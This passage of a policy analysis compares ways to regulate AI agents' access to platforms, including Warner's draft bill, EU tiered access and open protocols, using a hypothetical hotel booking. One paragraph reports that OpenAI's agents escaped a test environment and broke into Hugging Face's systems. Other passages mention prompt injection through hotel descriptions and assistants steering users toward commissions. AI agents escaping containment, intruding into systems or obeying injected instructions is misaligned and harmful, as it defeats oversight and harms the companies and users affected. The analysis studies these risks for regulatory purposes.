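An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the requirements, and it or an independent certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft does not make clear whether an agent may operate before that evaluation is complete. If it may, an unsafe agent could handle purchases before anyone has checked it; otherwise, a start-up could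 have to wait up to six months to launch.

Platforms would set their own security standards, limited to what is reasonably necessary, and file them with the FTC for publication. A platform that rejected an agent under these standards would have to give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would become public with sensitive data removed. The provider would have 14 days (a figure still in brackets in the draft) to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could also charge for heavy use. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

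The bill would also bind A, which an ordinary interoperability mandate would not. A's assistant could not benefit itself at the user's expense or use her data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties. Binding A addresses steering, which a duty on B alone would not. A could still earn commission from hotels, as long as it did not put the commission ahead of the user's interests.

That condition would be hard to enforce. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that an honest misunderstanding of what a user wants may look the same as favouritism. If the assistant books a hotel that pays A €15, it may have done so for the commission or because it overestimated how much she cares about a quiet street. Goodman also says that reliable records of what an agent did and why do not yet exist. The draft requires only a record of actions,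 which is more achievable but might not show the reason for the choice.

The bill also would not resolve the current dispute over whether Perplexity's shopping agent could lawfully access Amazon's store through the user's browser. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill creates a separate means of access for agents and does not address agents that operate the user's own browser. It would therefore give Perplexity a second way to access the store.

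### Access in tiers

Năsulea and Năsulea propose three levels of access in their briefing for EPICENTER. Any registered developer could use ordinary app interfaces. The microphone, screen contents, wake words and AI chips would be open only to services that had passed an independent audit under the Cyber Resilience Act. Access to search data would require a privacy assessment, limits on how the data is used and auditable rules for deleting it. Users could grant or refuse deep access and change their minds later.

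In a survey by the software company Gravitee, only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents had gone live with full security and IT approval. The figure concerns companies' own agents rather than assistants that consumers install, but it suggests that a regulator should not assume someone has already checked an agent.

The proposal for phones would need changes before it could apply to B. Its tiers depend on how deeply a service accesses a device, but a booking site might use the same ordinary interface to quote a price and to take €420. Tiers for agents would need to be based on an action's consequences, as they are in European banking law.

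The briefing goes further than Android's new certification scheme by calling for an automatic review whenever AI capabilities change significantly. The EU's cyber security agency and its AI Office would help define what counts as a significant change. The briefing does not say who would hear a rejected developer's complaint.

### A common protocol without a duty to admit

Under this option, B would have to support an open protocol but could still refuse A's assistant. The idea has a precedent in debates about social media. Goodman describes a 2019 paper in which Mike Masnick argued for open protocols so that users could choose their own filters and interfaces.

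Britain's CMA favours shared standards for agents, as do Sharma and colleagues, but the idea has no clear legislative sponsor yet. In China, ByteDance's private rules for its phone assistant already work in a similar way.

A US disclosure bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would fit this option well. Introduced in July, it would require AI-powered stealth crawlers to identify themselves to websites and state their purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). A similar rule for agents would let B make an informed decision about access, including whether to exclude a competitor.

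### A horizontal duty modelled on messaging

The last option would require a large agent provider to answer requests from any other provider's agent free of charge and to preserve the security its own users have. Neither Warner's bill nor the Commission's 2026 review of the DMA proposes this for agents.

The closest American text is the *ACCESS Act of 2025*, which Warner introduced in May 2025. It would require large messaging, photo-sharing and social networking services to interoperate with competitors, and let users appoint another company to manage their accounts. Congress never adopted an earlier version that Warner proposed in 2019. In the EU, the European Commission found that the DMA needs no revision for now, though it named the law's application to AI as an area for particular attention. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission's review also left generative AI off the DMA's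 list of services.

### The options side by side

The last two columns show how such laws would probably work, since nobody has drafted them for agents.

| | Competition law | User-authorised access | Tiered access | Common protocol | Horizontal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporter | ICLE | Senator Warner | Năsulea and Năsulea | CMA and Sharma and colleagues, for shared standards only | No sponsor for agents |
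| Who is bound | Dominant companies | Platforms with over 50 million US customers | Gatekeepers, for phones and search data | Providers the law names | Large agent providers |
| Who may demand access | Nobody in advance, but excluded companies can complain | Registered agents with a user's authorisation | Any developer for basic functions, certified ones for the rest | Nobody | Any provider of agents |
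| Security conditions | The company must justify them in each case | Set by the platform and published | Independent audit for deep access | Those in the protocol, plus each provider's own | Equal security, with an integrity exception |
| Who decides on refusals | Competition authority, then courts | Platform, then FTC | Not specified | Each provider | Provider, then regulator |
| Who pays for access | Depends on the case | Agent's provider, above a usage threshold | Not specified, but Android access is free under the DMA | Whatever the companies agree | The provider that must open up |
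| How the rule changes | New cases | FTC rules and federal technical standards | Review when AI capabilities change | New versions of the protocol | Periodic review and new legislation |

A law could combine several of these forms, as Warner's draft does by using independent certifiers and directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify open protocols.

### The Lisbon booking under each option

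Suppose it is March, the conference is in May, and B refuses to deal with A's assistant. Suppose also that each rule applies where the user lives and that B is large enough to be covered by it.

Under competition law, A can complain, but the conference will be over before anything changes. Even the emergency order on WhatsApp took almost eight months. The user has to book the room herself or let the assistant try another site.

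Under Warner's draft, B has to admit the assistant if A has registered and the user has authorised it. The assistant can then search and book through her account. If B cites a security problem, A has 14 days to fix it, so she might still get her room through the assistant in time. If A has to appeal, she probably won't, because the draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision.

The draft bill treats a booking between two agents differently from one in which the assistant uses B's interface directly. An agent may not pass on a user's authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed and the second agent is subject to the same duties. Asking B's agent for prices probably transfers no authority, but letting it choose a room and charge the user's card probably does. B's agent would then owe loyalty to the user while selling B's rooms. B could avoid this conflict by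 leaving the choice to A's assistant. The bill therefore seems better suited to assistants that use platforms directly than to agents that delegate work to each other.

With tiers based on consequences, any assistant could ask B for prices, but only a certified one could book. If A's assistant were not certified, the user would receive three offers and complete the purchase herself. The EPICENTER proposal as written would help A's assistant use her phone but would impose no obligations on B.

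Under a protocol duty, A's assistant could ask for a room in a format B's agent understands, but B's agent could still answer "rejected". The user would at least find out immediately and could go elsewhere. Under a horizontal duty, B's agent would have to reply with an offer, but the user could complete the booking through the assistant only if the law counted payment as a basic function.

If B is a small hotel site, most of these differences disappear. It probably isn't dominant and falls below Warner's threshold, and a horizontal duty modelled on messaging wouldn't cover it either. Only a protocol rule that applied to companies of every size would change anything for her, and B could still refuse even then.

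### How strict the security conditions should be

A platform that writes its own security rules can write them so that competitors fail to meet them. Warner's proposal would make the rules, the refusals and the reasons public, which would help by exposing any pattern of refusals aimed at competitors. But the FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. A platform could usually support a refusal by citing the risk of prompt injection.

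The draft also does not expressly require B's own agent to meet the security standards B sets for others. Its general ban on discrimination might imply this requirement, but stating it would be safer and would give B a reason to keep the standards achievable.

Appeals also require a regulator that both sides trust. Goodman doubts that the FTC is independent enough, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. An FTC under political pressure could admit a favoured company's agent to the register or remove a disfavoured company's agent.

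Weak conditions also carry risks. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents exploited vulnerabilities and needed no interoperability interface, so refusing to interoperate would not have kept them out. But the incident shows that a well-known provider can lose control of its agents, which is a reason to check the agent as well as the company behind it.

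The incident has already influenced other legislation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a House bill in September that would set security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. Common standards could replace some of the rules that each platform would otherwise write for itself.

One level of strictness is unlikely to suit every task. Suppose 100 agents apply for access and five of them are dangerous. A strict test rejects four of the five, but also a fifth of the safe agents, which is 19. A lenient test rejects two of the five and only 2% of the safe agents, or about two. The strict test therefore keeps out two more dangerous agents, but also about 17 more safe ones. That may be worthwhile for agents that can charge a card, but it seems excessive for agents that only ask for prices.

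This is the best argument for tiers, though the proposed certificate has limits. An audit under the Cyber Resilience Act can show that a company built its product carefully and repairs flaws, but a carefully built assistant may still obey a malicious instruction in a hotel description. The audit would need to test the assistant with repeated attacks, and the certificate should probably expire when A replaces the underlying model.

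### Where to set the size threshold

A threshold spares newcomers the cost of building and defending an interface. But the EU's version leaves out some large AI companies. The Commission has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, none of which is primarily an AI company. Năsulea and Năsulea want a formal analysis of why OpenAI has not been designated.

ICLE sees the same gap as a reason for caution, but Warner's threshold would narrow it. The threshold names AI services and depends on current customers rather than a forecast of lasting power. A user could therefore use a competitor's agent to manage her account with a very large AI provider.

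The disadvantage is that the threshold is easy to cross. A service qualifies if it exceeds 50 million customers in any one month of the past year, whereas the DMA's presumption requires three years of high user numbers and a large turnover or market value. A travel site with one unusually busy July could come under the law and drop out a year later. Requiring six months above the threshold, for example, would still cover a fast-growing assistant much sooner than the DMA would.

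Customer numbers are also an imperfect measure of power. A small bank can be the only company able to show an agent a particular customer's balance. Europe's payment rules cover small banks too, and a law on agents with a size threshold might still need to cover smaller companies whose services users cannot easily replace. Exempting small hotel booking sites does less harm, because a user can usually try another site.

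### Whether the law should name a protocol

If the law named a protocol such as A2A, a small provider could build one connection and know that every covered company had to support it. Regulators could also test compliance against a single specification. The objection is that the law would also preserve the protocol's flaws, and engineers might have to wait for lawmakers before fixing them.

Who controls the protocol also matters. Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Steptoe, warn that the owners of rights in a dominant agent standard could restrict its use or demand licence fees. Publishing the code does not fully remove this risk, because a third party may later claim a patent on part of the standard. They also cite a lawsuit in which CoKinetic accused Panasonic of failing to share airline entertainment software as its open-source licence required.

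Warner's draft leaves the choice of protocol to NIST, which would have 180 days to identify protocols free of licence fees and patent restrictions, or to publish model standards if none exist. This is more flexible than naming a protocol in the law. But the draft defines an open protocol as one that governs how large platforms exchange data with each other. Read literally, that definition might exclude MCP, which connects agents to tools, and perhaps A2A. The deadlines are out of order, since platforms would have to document their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST had to finish.

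Goodman thinks the problem of immature technology can be overcome if public institutions can push the development of standards and auditing. That is a reason for the law to specify required results, such as a working way to withdraw an agent's authority, and leave the message format to a body that can revise it. Small providers would still need protection from sudden changes. Warner's draft requires only "reasonable advance notice" when a platform alters its interface, which could mean anything from a week to a year. A regulator could adopt MCP's twelve-month minimum instead, with an exception for urgent security repairs.
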